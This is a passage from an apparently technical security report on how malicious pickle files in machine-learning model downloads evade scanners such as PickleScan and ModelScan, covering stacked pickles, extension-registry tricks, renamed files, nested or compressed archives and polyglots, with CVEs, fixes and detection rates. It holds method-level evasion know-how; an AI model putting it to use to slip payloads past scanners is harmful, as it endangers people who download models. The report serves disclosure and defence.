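PickleScan's developers added support for pickle's features one at a time. Its release notes list support for memoized values in version 0.0.8, the PUT opcodes in 0.0.10 and the INST opcode in 0.0.12. The unpickler memoizes a value by storing it under a number so that it can fetch it later. If a stream fetches a module name this way, the opcode contains only its number, so a scanner has to keep its own copy of the store to find the name. INST is an older opcode that imports a class and creates an object from it in one step. Before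 version 0.0.12, PickleScan presumably missed these imports.

Extending the search to position 0 fixes one case, but a backward search still only approximates the stack. A string that appears close to STACK_GLOBAL may no longer be on the stack when the unpickler gets there, because the opcodes in between can remove or combine values. A scanner that keeps its own stack avoids this problem. It also needs a rule for values it can't work out, and the safe rule is to list the import as unknown and raise an alarm.

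### Several pickles in one file

A pickle ends at its STOP opcode, but the file may continue with another pickle. Python's ordinary loading function executes one pickle per call, so the number that run depends on how many times the loader calls it.

PyTorch itself used this arrangement before it switched to zip archives. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) identifies stacked pickles as a legitimate older PyTorch format, from version 0.1.10, and torch.load still accepts it. A file in this format contains five pickles in a row:

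| Order | Contents of the pickle |
|---|---|
| 1 | A fixed "magic number" that identifies the format |
| 2 | The version of the format |
| 3 | Technical details of the system that saved the file |
| 4 | The saved object |
| 5 | A list of the storages that follow |

The model's numbers follow the five pickles as raw bytes. torch.load reads all five pickles, and an attacker would normally put the payload in the fourth. A scanner that stops at the first STOP opcode examines only the magic number.

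*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) shows the disassembly of the first pickle in a malicious sample built this way. Its three opcodes give the protocol version, push one very large integer (PyTorch's magic number) and stop. This pickle imports nothing, so a scanner that reads only this pickle is right to find nothing wrong with it.

According to Pradhan and colleagues, the maintainers of PickleScan and other scanners responded to the disclosure of this attack by making their tools examine stacked pickles. They also added Python's zlib compression module to their lists of dangerous imports because the attack used it to disguise the payload.

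According to the notes collected by Safety CLI, PickleScan has supported files with several pickles since version 0.0.2, and in version 0.0.7 its developers corrected the loop that reads them.

ModelScan missed the same sample in Pradhan and colleagues' tests. *PoC*, an undated report on Hugging Face, describes the same weakness in version 0.8.8, which can stop after the first pickle in a PyTorch file of this kind. In the report's test, ModelScan reported no issues and returned exit code 0, its code for a clean scan, but torch.load ran the harmless payload when weights_only was off. ModelScan did flag the same dangerous call in a control file with a single pickle, so the fault was in how much of the file it read.

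Broken streams and the STACK_GLOBAL mistake both produce an error message, but a scan that stops after the first pickle ends normally. Blocking files whose scans fail would therefore miss a payload in a later pickle.

A scanner that stops early may do so because the raw numbers after the last pickle aren't opcodes, and parsing them as another pickle soon causes an error, even in a harmless file. To read an older PyTorch file correctly, a scanner should recognise the format from its magic number, read the same five pickles as torch.load and stop where the raw numbers begin. If the recipient's loader is unknown, the scanner can examine every pickle it finds, but it may raise false alarms about pickles that the loader would have ignored.

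A scanner can also fail while recognising the format. The last of the three pickle-related exceptions that Liu and colleagues found occurs in both PickleScan and ModelScan while they check the magic number.

### Objects that a pickle refers to by number

The opcodes EXT1, EXT2 and EXT4 import an object by number and differ only in whether that number takes up one, two or four bytes. The unpickler looks the number up in the extension registry, a table in Python's copyreg module that maps each number to a module name and an object name.

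The registry lets a program assign short codes to classes that it saves often. It is empty by default, so a scanner that reads one opcode at a time might treat EXT1 followed by the number 7 as a code that refers to no class.

But the registry is ordinary Python data in the memory of the program loading the file, and a pickle can change it during loading, so what 7 refers to depends on what the unpickler has already done. Suppose 7 has no entry when loading begins. If an earlier part of the stream registers the harmless class `Data` under 7, the later EXT1 will import `Data`. An attacker can register a dangerous function instead.

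In *DITTO*, Qin and colleagues identified this gap and made two test files to demonstrate it. One changed the registry directly, and the other used Python's function for adding entries to it. In both, a later opcode imported a function that runs operating-system commands, and the file used that function to print a harmless message. Python's own unpickler executed both files.

| Scanner | Finished scanning? | Result for the two files |
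|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Yes, both | No alarm for either |
| PickleScan | Yes, both | An alarm for both, because of an unknown import from copyreg |
| Fickling | No, neither | No verdict, because of a bug in how it parses binary data |

ModelScan's result is the worst of the three, since it looks exactly like the result for a clean file. Fickling at least failed visibly.

PickleScan flagged the pickle's import from copyreg, which it needed to change the registry, as unrecognised. The scanner didn't resolve the number to a function, so the command-running function never appeared in the results. A user would have seen a warning about an obscure part of Python's standard library and might well have dismissed it. PickleScan also flags many harmless models for unfamiliar imports, and Liu and colleagues warn that users who see such warnings repeatedly may stop reading them.

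The researchers' two files show that this kind of attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. They also show that a scanner that flags every unfamiliar import may catch the preparations for an attack even if it doesn't recognize the attack itself.

That advantage depends on the pickle itself adding the registry entries. If other software on the victim's machine has already added some, a pickle can use their numbers without importing anything from copyreg. A scanner that looks only for changes to the registry would miss this, although the method is much less useful to an attacker, who would be limited to objects that somebody else had registered.

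A scanner can close the gap by following every change that the stream makes to the registry and treating a number as unresolved whenever its meaning is uncertain, as Qin and colleagues' own scanner does. A simpler rule would be to flag any EXT opcode. The registry is empty by default, so a model that relies on it will load only where something has registered the right numbers, which gives people who share models little reason to use these opcodes. Nobody appears to have measured how many harmless models this rule would flag.

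Qin and colleagues informed the affected maintainers before they published, but they don't mention a fix.

### Repairs so far

PickleScan's maintainers have fixed most of these defects, but several remain open in ModelScan. The table gives their latest public status as of early December 2026.

| Defect | What the scanner has to track | PickleScan | ModelScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream that breaks after the payload, including at an unknown opcode | The imports before the error, and the fact that the scan is incomplete | Repaired after the nullifAI report | Repair proposed in August 2025, but not adopted by May 2026 |
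| Miscounted search for STACK_GLOBAL's arguments | The values on the stack, including any fetched from the memo store | Repaired in 0.0.27 | No released repair evident |
| Several pickles in one file | Where each pickle ends, and how many the loader will read | Repaired | Still present in 0.8.8 |
| Changes to the extension registry | Every change to the registry, or simply every EXT opcode | Flags the copyreg import but does not identify the function | No repair evident |

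*Fix Pickle Vulnerability Detection Gap*, by the GitHub user ready-research (2025), proposes a repair for ModelScan. The scanner would examine opcodes as it reads them and postpone any error until it has collected the imports. It would also recognise more kinds of text as possible arguments to STACK_GLOBAL and handle non-text values more carefully. If one member of a zip archive were damaged, ModelScan would still scan the others. The proposal credits PickleScan as its inspiration.

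In ready-research's own test on 60 malicious pickles, ModelScan detected 22 before the changes and all 60 afterwards. It is unclear how much the better parsing contributed, because the same proposal adds many functions to ModelScan's denylist. Some of the 38 extra detections must have come from the longer list, since the proposal mentions known dangerous functions that ModelScan had not recognised. The reported results cover only malicious files, so they don't measure how many false alarms the new version would raise.

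## What happens when the scanner misjudges what kind of file it has?

In the cases so far, the scanner correctly identified the file as a zip archive with a pickle inside or a bare pickle stream. It has to identify every file's format before it can choose a parser, a step that programmers call dispatch. The loader has to do the same, and the two programs may use different clues. A program can go by the file's name, its opening bytes, or the function that the user called to load it. If the scanner and the loader identify the file differently, the scanner applies the wrong parser or none at all, however well its pickle parser works.

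Each clue to a file's type has a weakness. The extension is unreliable because anyone can rename a file without changing its contents. Opening bytes are more reliable, because the loader often depends on them too, but pickle has no required ones. Most pickles begin with the PROTO opcode, but the unpickler accepts files without it. The function that the user calls to load the file would determine how it is read, but the scan usually happens before that call.

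According to PyTorch's source code, a recent version of torch.load determines a file's type by running the following tests in order and stopping at the first one the file passes.

| Test | What torch.load does with a file that passes |
|---|---|
| The name ends in `.safetensors` | Passes it to the safetensors library, which reads numerical data and no pickles |
| The first four bytes are a zip signature | Opens the archive and unpickles `data.pkl`, or calls a different loading function if the archive is in PyTorch's TorchScript format |
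| The file opens as a tar archive | Reads an early PyTorch format, or stops with an error if weights_only is on |
| None of the above | Treats the file as a series of stacked pickles and unpickles the first one |

torch.load makes the first test only if the user gives it a path. If the user's program opens the file itself and passes the open file, torch.load goes by content alone. The same file can therefore take two different routes, depending on how somebody wrote one line of code.

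The last row matters most for security because torch.load has no test for a plain pickle. It unpickles any file it can't identify as another format, and only afterwards checks whether the result is what a PyTorch file should contain.

### A malicious pickle renamed `model.bin`

JFrog reported a defect in dispatch, CVE-2025-10155, to PickleScan's maintainers in June 2025, along with the CRC defect. GitHub's *Picklescan Bypass is Possible via File Extension Mismatch* (2025) includes the faulty code from the function `scan_bytes`.

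This function looked at the file's extension first. If the extension was on a list of PyTorch extensions, such as `.bin` or `.pt`, the function called a PyTorch parser, and if the extension was on a similar list for NumPy, it called a NumPy parser. It examined the file's contents only if the extension was on neither list. In that case it checked for a zip archive, then for a 7z archive, and otherwise scanned the file as a plain pickle.

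PickleScan could already recognise a file by its contents, then, but a familiar extension kept it from trying. To demonstrate this, JFrog downloaded a malicious `model.pkl` from Hugging Face. PickleScan correctly reported a dangerous import, Python's `exec` function, which runs any code passed to it. JFrog then copied the file to `model.bin` without changing a byte of it and scanned the copy:

1. PickleScan found `.bin` on its list and called the PyTorch parser.
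2. The parser expected either a zip archive or the older stacked format, which begins with PyTorch's magic number.
3. The file was a plain pickle and had neither, so the parser raised an error about an invalid magic number.
4. `scan_bytes` caught the error and returned a failed result with an empty list of findings. It never called the plain pickle parser, which had found the payload in `model.pkl`.

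torch.load isn't misled by the new name. It finds no zip signature and no tar archive, so it unpickles the start of the file, and the payload runs. JFrog writes that the model "is loaded successfully", which is probably too strong for a plain pickle. torch.load unpickles the first object in order to compare it with the magic number, and an object that doesn't match should make the load fail. By then the payload has already run, so the victim might see an error message and assume that the download was damaged.

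The defect affected every version of PickleScan up to 0.0.30, and the maintainers fixed it in 0.0.31. JFrog's *PickleScan Bypass via File Extension Mismatch* (2025) offers no mitigation for people who couldn't upgrade. JFrog's test shows that renaming a plain pickle back to `.pkl` before scanning would have worked, but a user would have had to know that the file was a plain pickle.

GitHub's advisory recommends scanning every file as a plain pickle, whether or not the PyTorch scan succeeds. The patch it suggests is weaker, because the code still returns as soon as the PyTorch scan succeeds and tries other formats only after a failure. Miggo similarly describes the released fix as removing the early return after a failed PyTorch scan. Trying other formats after a failure is enough for `model.bin`, but the difference between the recommendation and the patch matters for files that are valid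 in more than one format, because a successful scan in one format doesn't show whether the file is safe in another.

### A magic number that the pickle computes

The magic number also caused one of the nine exceptions that Liu and colleagues found in scanners and their libraries. OSV's *Picklescan (scan_pytorch) Bypass via dynamic eval MAGIC_NUMBER* (2026) explains why.

PickleScan split the first pickle into opcodes, looked for one that pushes an integer by checking for INT or LONG in its name, and compared that integer with PyTorch's magic number. PyTorch instead unpickles the first pickle and compares the resulting object with the magic number.

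The two methods give the same answer for files that torch.save writes, because torch.save writes the number out in full. But a pickle can instead call a function that returns the number. PickleScan then finds no integer in the stream, while PyTorch gets the value it expects. In the advisory's test, PickleScan reported an invalid magic number and zero scanned files. With weights_only turned off, torch.load accepted the same file and ran a harmless payload from a later pickle.

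This file would look less suspicious to the victim than the renamed `model.bin`. Its magic number is correct, so `torch.load` would not stop at that point, and the rest of the file can contain a working model.

In a legitimate file of this type, the first pickle imports nothing, so a scanner can block the file if it finds any import there. It doesn't need to find out what the function call returns, which would require executing the call and defeat the purpose of scanning.

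GitLab's *Picklescan (scan_pytorch) Bypass via dynamic eval MAGIC_NUMBER* appeared in February 2026, six months after Liu and colleagues published the exception. It gives 1.0.3 as the first fixed version and lists all earlier versions as affected, but some of those may have been safer than the list suggests. The error message in the advisory's test matches the wording of the one in PickleScan's code before 0.0.31, which the suggested patch for CVE-2025-10155 would have replaced. If the test used such an old version, it doesn't show what later versions did. From 0.0.31 onwards, a failed PyTorch scan should have led to a plain pickle scan, which should have detected the function call at the front of the file.

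### Pickles with unexpected names inside an archive

Once a scanner has opened an archive, it has to repeat the dispatch step for each member. PickleScan also used the extension here, scanning members with names such as `data.pkl` and ignoring those whose extensions it didn't associate with pickles.

This would be harmless if torch.load only ever unpickled `data.pkl`. GitHub's *PyTorch Model Files Can Bypass Pickle Scanners via Unexpected Pickle Extensions* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-1889, points out that torch.load accepts an argument naming a different member to unpickle. The torch.load documentation doesn't describe this argument, but it works because torch.load passes any extra arguments on to an internal function.

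The victim wouldn't need to use the argument. In the advisory's example, `data.pkl` itself calls `torch.load` a second time on the same archive and directs it to another pickle, which contains the payload and has an extension that PickleScan ignored. `data.pkl` contains only a request to load a model file, with no command and none of the functions usually associated with attacks.

PickleScan failed in two ways. It never opened the member that contained the payload. It also read the call to torch.load in `data.pkl` but, because of a gap in its list of functions, didn't recognise that the call could be dangerous. Fixing either problem would have stopped this attack.

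Trevor Madge of Sonatype discovered the defect, and PickleScan's maintainers fixed it in version 0.0.22. Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1889* recommends that PickleScan scan every file in an archive, whatever its name, and block torch.load and a helper function used in the example. It also recommends recognising pickles by their opening bytes, but the two bytes it gives are those of a pickle in protocol version 5. A scanner that looked only for those bytes would miss the example pickle in the first section, which uses version 4, and could miss pickles without a PROTO opcode, which can begin with almost any opcode. Scanning every file avoids this problem, though it takes longer and will produce errors for files that aren't pickles.

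GitHub rates this defect as moderate, at 5.3 out of 10, and JFrog rates CVE-2025-10155 as critical, at 9.3. Yet only the higher-rated defect produced an error message, on the renamed `model.bin`. A policy of blocking failed scans would therefore have stopped that file but let through the pickle with an unexpected extension.

The March 2025 advisory for CVE-2025-1889 classified the weakness as reliance on a file's name or extension. Less than four months later, JFrog reported the same weakness in how PickleScan handles whole files.

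### One pickle under seven extensions

Hugging Face's scan has depended on file extensions too. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes uploading a malicious pickle to the site, with Hugging Face's permission, under several extensions. PickleScan flagged the file when it ended in `.pkl`, `.pt`, `.h5` or `.onnx`. When it ended in `.json`, `.skops` or `.keras`, the site reported that the same file was "not a pickle".

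The `.h5` and `.onnx` extensions belong to non-pickle formats, so PickleScan must have examined the contents of those files rather than relying on the extensions. It evidently didn't do so for the other three. A "not a pickle" result is more harmful than an error because users would take it as a finding about the file's contents.

The researchers found that Skops could unpickle a file with a name like `model.skops`, so such a name did not always protect the victim. Skops is a library for saving models made with scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, in a format intended to be safer than pickle. It can also generate a model card, a page of documentation about a model, and may load the model to do so. If the file was a zip archive, Skops used its own loader, with all its security checks. Otherwise, it switched without warning to `joblib.load`, which can run code from a pickle.

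Skops chose how to load a file based on its contents, while Hugging Face's scan went by the extension. Skops would therefore load a file named `.skops` as a pickle even though the scanner had not treated it as one. Skops's maintainers fixed the defect, CVE-2025-54886, in version 0.13.0, which uses Joblib only if the user explicitly allows it.

Hugging Face still labeled the researchers' file "Unsafe" overall, because the site also runs scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, and both flagged it. Some scanners depend less on file names than others. The scanners that Lan and colleagues tested gave the same verdict in all 15 of their comparisons of renamed files.

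### How Liu and colleagues found 22 loading paths

A scanner can identify the outermost format correctly and still not reach the pickle, because the pickle may be inside a container that the scanner has no code to open. Which containers matter depends on which ones the loaders can open, and Liu and colleagues set out to list those.

They started from the model formats covered by a Protect AI programme that pays for reports of vulnerabilities in model files. For each machine-learning library, they used CodeQL, a tool that traces how data moves through source code, to extract every chain of function calls from the library's documented loading functions to Python's pickle-loading functions.

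Some libraries never call pickle directly but call another library that does, so the researchers added functions such as torch.load to the list of end points and ran the analysis again. They found indirect calls like this in five libraries and manually reviewed the others in case CodeQL had missed something.

A chain of calls shows that pickle data might get through, but not what the file must look like. So the researchers next read the code along each chain to see where it unpacked, decompressed or decoded data, and built a test file for each path to confirm that a payload would run. They ended up with 22 paths in seven groups.

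| From the outside of the file to the pickle | Paths | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pickle | 1 | NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch |
| Archive, then pickle | 2 | Zip in NumPy, PyTorch and Keras; tar in PyTorch and NeMo |
| Compression, then pickle | 6 | Joblib |
| Compression, then archive, then pickle | 1 | TorchServe |
| Archive, then compression, then pickle | 6 | NeMo files that contain a Joblib file |
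| Archive, then archive, then pickle | 4 | TorchServe, Keras, NeMo |
| Compression, then two archives, then pickle | 2 | TorchServe |

The total of 22 paths depends on how they are counted. A plain pickle counts as one path, even though three libraries read it. Each of Joblib's six compression formats counts as two, one for standalone Joblib files and one for Joblib files inside a NeMo archive, and together these make up 12 of the 22. A scanner that could decompress the six formats and look inside NeMo archives would cover all 12, so covering the 19 paths that every scanner in the study missed would take fewer than 19 separate fixes.

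The study also found gaps within a single path. For example, ModelScan could find a pickle in a PyTorch zip archive but not in a `.keras` file, which is also a zip archive. Detection evidently depended on more than whether ModelScan could open the container.

### Compression in Joblib

Many people use the Python library joblib to save scikit-learn models. Its saving function, joblib.dump, can compress the file, and its loading function can decompress zlib, gzip, bz2, lzma, xz and lz4. The user doesn't have to name the format when loading, and the extension can be `.joblib` whichever format is used.

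A compressed pickle looks like random bytes to a scanner that can't decompress it. Any text in the pickle, such as a module name, is no longer readable, and the first byte belongs to the compression format and isn't a pickle opcode. If the scanner tries to parse the file as a pickle, it will probably fail at once. If it checks for a pickle before parsing, it may find none and skip the file.

The zip archives described earlier had contradictory records or wrong checksums, but here the attacker doesn't need to tamper with anything. Joblib produces compressed files when someone turns on a documented option, so a scanner can't treat compression as suspicious in itself. It has to decompress the file and scan the result.

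### PyTorch's old tar format

torch.save no longer writes tar archives, but torch.load still reads them. Liu and colleagues date the end of the tar format to PyTorch 1.6, when zip became the default. Trail of Bits' list of formats, which has a tar format in version 0.1.1 and stacked pickles from version 0.1.10, suggests that it went out of use much earlier. Either way, an attacker has to assemble the archive by hand, and the researchers did so and confirmed that PyTorch 2.5.0 ran the payload.

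torch.load takes three members from the archive, named `storages`, `tensors` and `pickle`. Despite the names, all three contain pickles. None has an extension, so a scanner that chooses members by extension would ignore all of them.

A scanner that opened them would still have to follow the format closely. According to PyTorch's code, `storages` begins with a pickle that gives the number of storages. Each storage then has a pickle that describes it, followed by its numbers as raw bytes. A final pickle describes how parts of the model share the storages. A scanner that parsed the whole member as a series of pickles would fail at the raw numbers after the second pickle, and one that stopped there would miss the later pickles. To find the next pickle, a scanner has to work out how many bytes the numbers take up, as `torch.load` does.

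With weights_only on, torch.load refuses this format before it unpickles anything.

### Archives inside archives

The remaining paths come from tools that package a model with other files. TorchServe, which runs PyTorch models on a server, uses packages that are either `.mar` files, which are zip archives, or gzip-compressed tar archives. The PyTorch file inside can itself be a zip archive or an old tar archive, and TorchServe passes it to `torch.load`.

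Keras, a library for building neural networks, saves a model as a `.keras` file, which is a zip archive. One option stores the weights inside it in NumPy's `.npz` format, which is also a zip archive, and NumPy loads the arrays from this second archive. NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for speech and language models, uses tar archives with the extension `.nemo`. Most contain a PyTorch file. One type of speech model can also load a Joblib file, depending on a setting in the archive's configuration, which the attacker controls.

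For all of these, a scanner has to unpack the outer archive and then scan each member as a new file. A scanner that examines only the first level may find a file called `model.pt` but be unable to inspect its contents.

The maintainers disagreed about whose problem this was. Keras's developers closed their path in version 3.9.0. TorchServe's developers regarded PyTorch files inside a `.mar` package as an intended feature, which is reasonable, since TorchServe is meant to run PyTorch models. NVIDIA restricted what NeMo can load through Joblib but postponed a decision on the torch.load path for a year, because it knew of no fix that would avoid "rendering the application unusable". Protect AI improved its online scanner to handle Joblib compression and nested zip archives.

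NeMo can therefore keep loading files through torch.load for as long as its own files depend on it, and a scanner has to follow the same loading path to protect NeMo's users.

### The 7z files on Hugging Face

PyTorch's torch.load can't open 7z archives by default, and 7z isn't among the containers that Liu and colleagues found in any of the five libraries. The 7z packaging of the two nullifAI repositories that ReversingLabs found is therefore not a case in which PickleScan and PyTorch read the same file differently, although the repositories are sometimes taken as one.

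In the notation of the first section, L(*f*) for such a file doesn't include the payload if the loader is torch.load. The file is an example of unexamined content if the loading path starts with a separate unpacking program. ReversingLabs doesn't say how the attackers expected victims to unpack the file.

Scanners still have good reason to open 7z archives, because people unpack what they download. By mid-2025, PickleScan had code for them, as the excerpt in GitHub's advisory for CVE-2025-10155 shows. But `scan_bytes` ran that code only for files whose extensions were on neither the PyTorch nor the NumPy list. A 7z archive named `pytorch_model.bin` would have gone to the PyTorch parser instead, and `scan_bytes` would have returned early after the parser's error, ending the scan.

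### Eight formats for PyTorch models

A file's extension is poor evidence of its format, partly because PyTorch has changed its file format several times while keeping the same extensions. Trail of Bits catalogued eight formats that people call PyTorch files, and Fickling can identify all of them. Several are versions of TorchScript, which stores a model's program along with its weights so that the model can run outside Python.

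| Format | Structure | Does torch.load read it? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch v0.1.1 | Tar archive with `sys_info`, `pickle`, `storages` and `tensors` | Yes |
| PyTorch v0.1.10 | Stacked pickles | Yes |
| PyTorch v1.3 | Zip archive with `data.pkl` | Yes |
| TorchScript v1.0 | Zip archive with `model.json` | No |
| TorchScript v1.1 | Zip archive with `model.json` and `attributes.pkl` | No |
| TorchScript v1.3 | Zip archive with `data.pkl` and `constants.pkl` | No |
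| TorchScript v1.4 | The same, with a version record of 2 or higher | Yes |
| PyTorch model archive | Zip archive with Python code and pickles | No, but TorchServe does |

Six of the eight formats are zip archives, so a scanner can't locate the pickles from the zip signature alone. In one format the only pickle is `data.pkl`, in another it is `attributes.pkl`, and two of the TorchScript formats have two pickles each. Trail of Bits included formats that `torch.load` no longer reads, since other programs may still accept them.

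New files can also be in old formats. According to PyTorch's documentation, torch.save still writes the pre-1.6 format if the user asks for it. Trail of Bits saved the same image-recognition model twice with a current version of PyTorch, once with default settings and once with this option. Both files had the extension `.pth`, but the first was a zip archive and the second was a series of stacked pickles. Fickling identified both formats correctly.

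Descriptions of a format can also be stricter than the loader. The tar archives in the catalogue have four members, but torch.load never opens one of them, `sys_info`, and can load an archive without it. A scanner that required all four members to recognise the format would miss files that torch.load accepts, so its tests should be no stricter than the loader's.

### Files that are valid in two formats

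Dispatch normally relies on every file having one correct format. A polyglot file is valid in more than one format, so two programs can identify its format differently without either being wrong. An attacker can build a polyglot that is a harmless model in one format and a malicious model in another.

Pickle and zip are easy to combine because they are read from opposite ends. The unpickler ignores anything after the STOP opcode, and many zip programs accept other data before the archive. A file can therefore begin with a pickle and end with a zip archive, and Fickling can build such files for testing. Trail of Bits' example is a model in the stacked-pickle format followed by a TorchServe package.

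torch.load would read the first part of this file. It checks for a zip signature only in the first four bytes, and a comment in PyTorch's source code explains that this is deliberately stricter than the test in Python's zipfile module. TorchServe would read the second part. A scanner that relied on zipfile's test would side with TorchServe: it would identify the file as a zip archive and scan the package at the end, and its report would be accurate for a TorchServe user and worthless for someone who called torch.load.

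Formats that don't use pickle can also have polyglots. When Trail of Bits audited safetensors, it made several files that were valid both as safetensors and in another format. The developers have since fixed the problem.

Fickling reports that the example file is most likely in the stacked-pickle format but could also be a valid PyTorch model archive. The alternative format is the more useful part of the report for a scanner, because choosing the most likely format means guessing which loader the recipient will use, and a wrong guess leaves the payload unexamined. A scanner that knows both possible formats can scan the file once in each and block it if either scan finds something dangerous. If it has no parser for one of the formats, it should report the scan as incomplete.

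## How often do these evasions work, and have attackers used them?

Most of the defects described so far were found with a test file that got past one or two scanners. In 2025, Liu and colleagues ran a broader test, giving their malicious files for all 22 loading paths and all nine exceptions to four scanners: PickleScan 0.0.26, ModelScan 0.8.5, Hugging Face's installation of PickleScan, and an online scanner from Protect AI whose results also appear on Hugging Face.

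### A test with an obvious payload

The files for the 22 loading paths all carried the same payload, a call to `os.system`, the Python function that runs operating-system commands. The researchers chose it as the easiest payload to detect, and all four scanners caught it in a plain pickle. A scanner that misses the same call inside a tar archive must have failed to reach or read the pickle, because its list of dangerous functions already covers the call.

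The study also tested the opposite combination. The researchers collected 133 less familiar functions that an attacker could use or combine, and put them in ordinary pickle files, which all four scanners can read. Protect AI's scanner missed 89% of these files, and the other three missed nearly all of them. If the loading-path test had used such functions, a scanner could have missed a file because of either the function or the loading path. An attacker can combine both methods by hiding an unfamiliar function in an unusual container.

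Even with the obvious payload, all four scanners missed 19 of the 22 paths. The other three were a plain pickle, a pickle in a zip archive, and a pickle in a zip archive inside another zip archive. Only Protect AI's scanner handled any nested archives, and it still missed a NumPy archive inside a `.keras` file. Hugging Face's PickleScan found pickles in PyTorch zip archives but not in NumPy or Keras ones.

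Seven of the nine exceptions defeated all four scanners: the six zipfile errors and one of the three faults in reading pickles.

The 19 of 22 paths, about 86%, aren't an attacker's chance of success, because some paths are far more common than others and the scanners did handle the zip format that `torch.save` writes by default. The victim also has to use the right loader, such as `joblib.load` for a compressed Joblib file or `torch.load` with `weights_only` off for an old tar file.

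Attackers choose the path, and they can test files against PickleScan and ModelScan on their own computers before uploading anything. A file that gets past a given version of a scanner once will normally get past it every time. An attacker who knows which scanner and loader the victim uses therefore has a much better chance of success than an average across paths would suggest.

### The retest of October 2026

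Qin and colleagues repeated part of this test for their October 2026 paper. They followed the earlier study's instructions to build seven files, one in PyTorch's tar format and one in each of Joblib's six compression formats. The payload again called `os.system`, this time to print a harmless message, and it ran when each of the seven files was loaded.

The researchers ran the latest versions of PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling on the seven files, and none of the tools completed a scan of any file. These paths were therefore still open in the publicly available tools more than a year after Liu and colleagues published their results.

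The retest left out the other 12 paths that every scanner had missed in 2025. All 12 pass through a tar archive, so the same scanners probably wouldn't do much better on them, although a scanner could in principle open ordinary tar archives and still fail on PyTorch's unusual one. The retest also left out the online scanners, so it doesn't show how well Protect AI's service works now that the company has improved it following the 2025 disclosure.

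### No verdict and a clean verdict

Qin and colleagues measure unfinished scans separately from missed attacks. "Scanning coverage" is the share of files for which a scanner finishes its analysis and gives a valid assessment. The false-negative rate is the share of malicious files that a scanner declares safe, counting only the files that it finished. PickleScan's false-negative rate on their full benchmark is therefore 0%, although it gave no verdict on seven files with a working payload.

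The benchmark contains 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones. The counts below follow from the paper's totals and percentages.

| Scanner | Malicious, flagged | Malicious, declared safe | Malicious, no verdict | Harmless, no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 85 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| ModelScan | 76 | 7 | 9 | 209 |
| Fickling | 82 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

Fickling's 82 detections are weak evidence that it can tell malicious models from harmless ones, because it also flagged 99.5% of the harmless models it finished scanning. The seven files listed as "declared safe" for ModelScan include the two that changed Python's extension registry.

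The harm from an unfinished scan depends on whether the company then allows the file. If a company used ModelScan and allowed every file the scanner didn't flag, 16 of the 92 malicious models would reach its users. Blocking files with unfinished scans as well would reduce that to seven, but it would also block 209 harmless models, or 22% of them. With PickleScan, the same policy would stop all seven malicious files that had no verdict, while blocking 11 harmless models, or about 1%, on top of the scanner's usual false alarms. The benchmark includes nine malicious files that the researchers built to evade scanners, so a company shouldn't expect the same proportions among the files it downloads.

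Someone who runs ModelScan by hand may not be able to tell an error from a clean report, since ModelScan can print "No issues found!" after an error. Liu and colleagues don't separate the two outcomes either. They grade each path as covered, partly covered or not covered, and a path graded as not covered could have produced an error message or a clean report.

### Unscanned pickles on Hugging Face

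Qin and colleagues surveyed popular recent Hugging Face repositories and found pickle files in 9.3% of them, 9,544 files in total. The table below shows the site's own result for each file and what the researchers found when they checked some of them by hand.

| Hugging Face's result | Pickle files | Inspected by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | No |
| Caution | 2,998 | No |
| Unsafe | 21 | All, and none was malicious |
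| No valid result | 685 | All, and none was malicious |

To find the 685, the researchers started with 1,266 files that had a suitable extension but no valid scan result. They tried to load the PyTorch files in an isolated container, opened the NumPy files in a restricted mode, and looked inside the NeMo archives. Of these files, 580 didn't need pickle, and one was inaccessible. The most popular unscanned pickle was an IBM Granite model with 2.6 million downloads a month.

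When the researchers ran PickleScan themselves on these 685 files with no result, it finished all but 11 (98.4%). Most of the missing results must therefore have a cause other than PickleScan being unable to read the files, such as an older version of the scanner or a scan that Hugging Face never completed. The researchers don't say which.

The researchers found nothing malicious among the 685 files without a valid scan result, but this is reassuring only about evasions that abort the scan. If a scanner misreads a file or skips part of it, the file will normally be among the 5,840 marked "safe", which nobody inspected. The researchers also inspected the 685 with `pickletools`, so they could have been misled wherever that module differs from the unpickler.

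The survey's cut-off of 1,000 downloads a month may also exclude malicious models uploaded under new accounts, because Hugging Face may remove these models before they reach that number.

Counting alarms can overstate the number of attacks. Most of the 21 "unsafe" files were harmless versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, which use a suspicious-looking Python function to rebuild part of the network. The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, reported that Protect AI had examined more than four million models on Hugging Face and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. Those issues are worth checking, but an unknown share of the models are harmless.

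### Malicious pickles that attackers uploaded

nullifAI, in early 2025, is still the documented case of attackers uploading pickles that a scanner couldn't read properly, and ReversingLabs thought it looked like a trial.

An upload from March 2026 may be another example, but it is not known why no scanner flagged it. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a repository presented as the language model Qwen2. It contained no weights, only a 10.2 KB pickle that opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. The repository had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner on Hugging Face either reported "No issue" or still had the file in its queue.

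This may have been a parser differential, but it may equally have been a function that none of the scanners that had finished recognised. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that using such a function is at least as easy as creating a parser differential. The queued scans had not started, so those scanners had neither misread the file nor approved it.

Other attackers didn't try to hide their payloads, or didn't succeed. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that downloaded a remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the victim's computer. Two of the files were 495 bytes long, far too small to hold a useful model. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about them.

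A warning doesn't necessarily stop a download. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Hala Ali, May 2026) described two malicious weight files that searched the victim's machine for sensitive data and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the model as unsafe, but anyone could still download it at the time of the report. An attacker gains little from evading the scanner if victims ignore warnings or download models through a script that never checks for them.

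### Attacks that didn't depend on pickle

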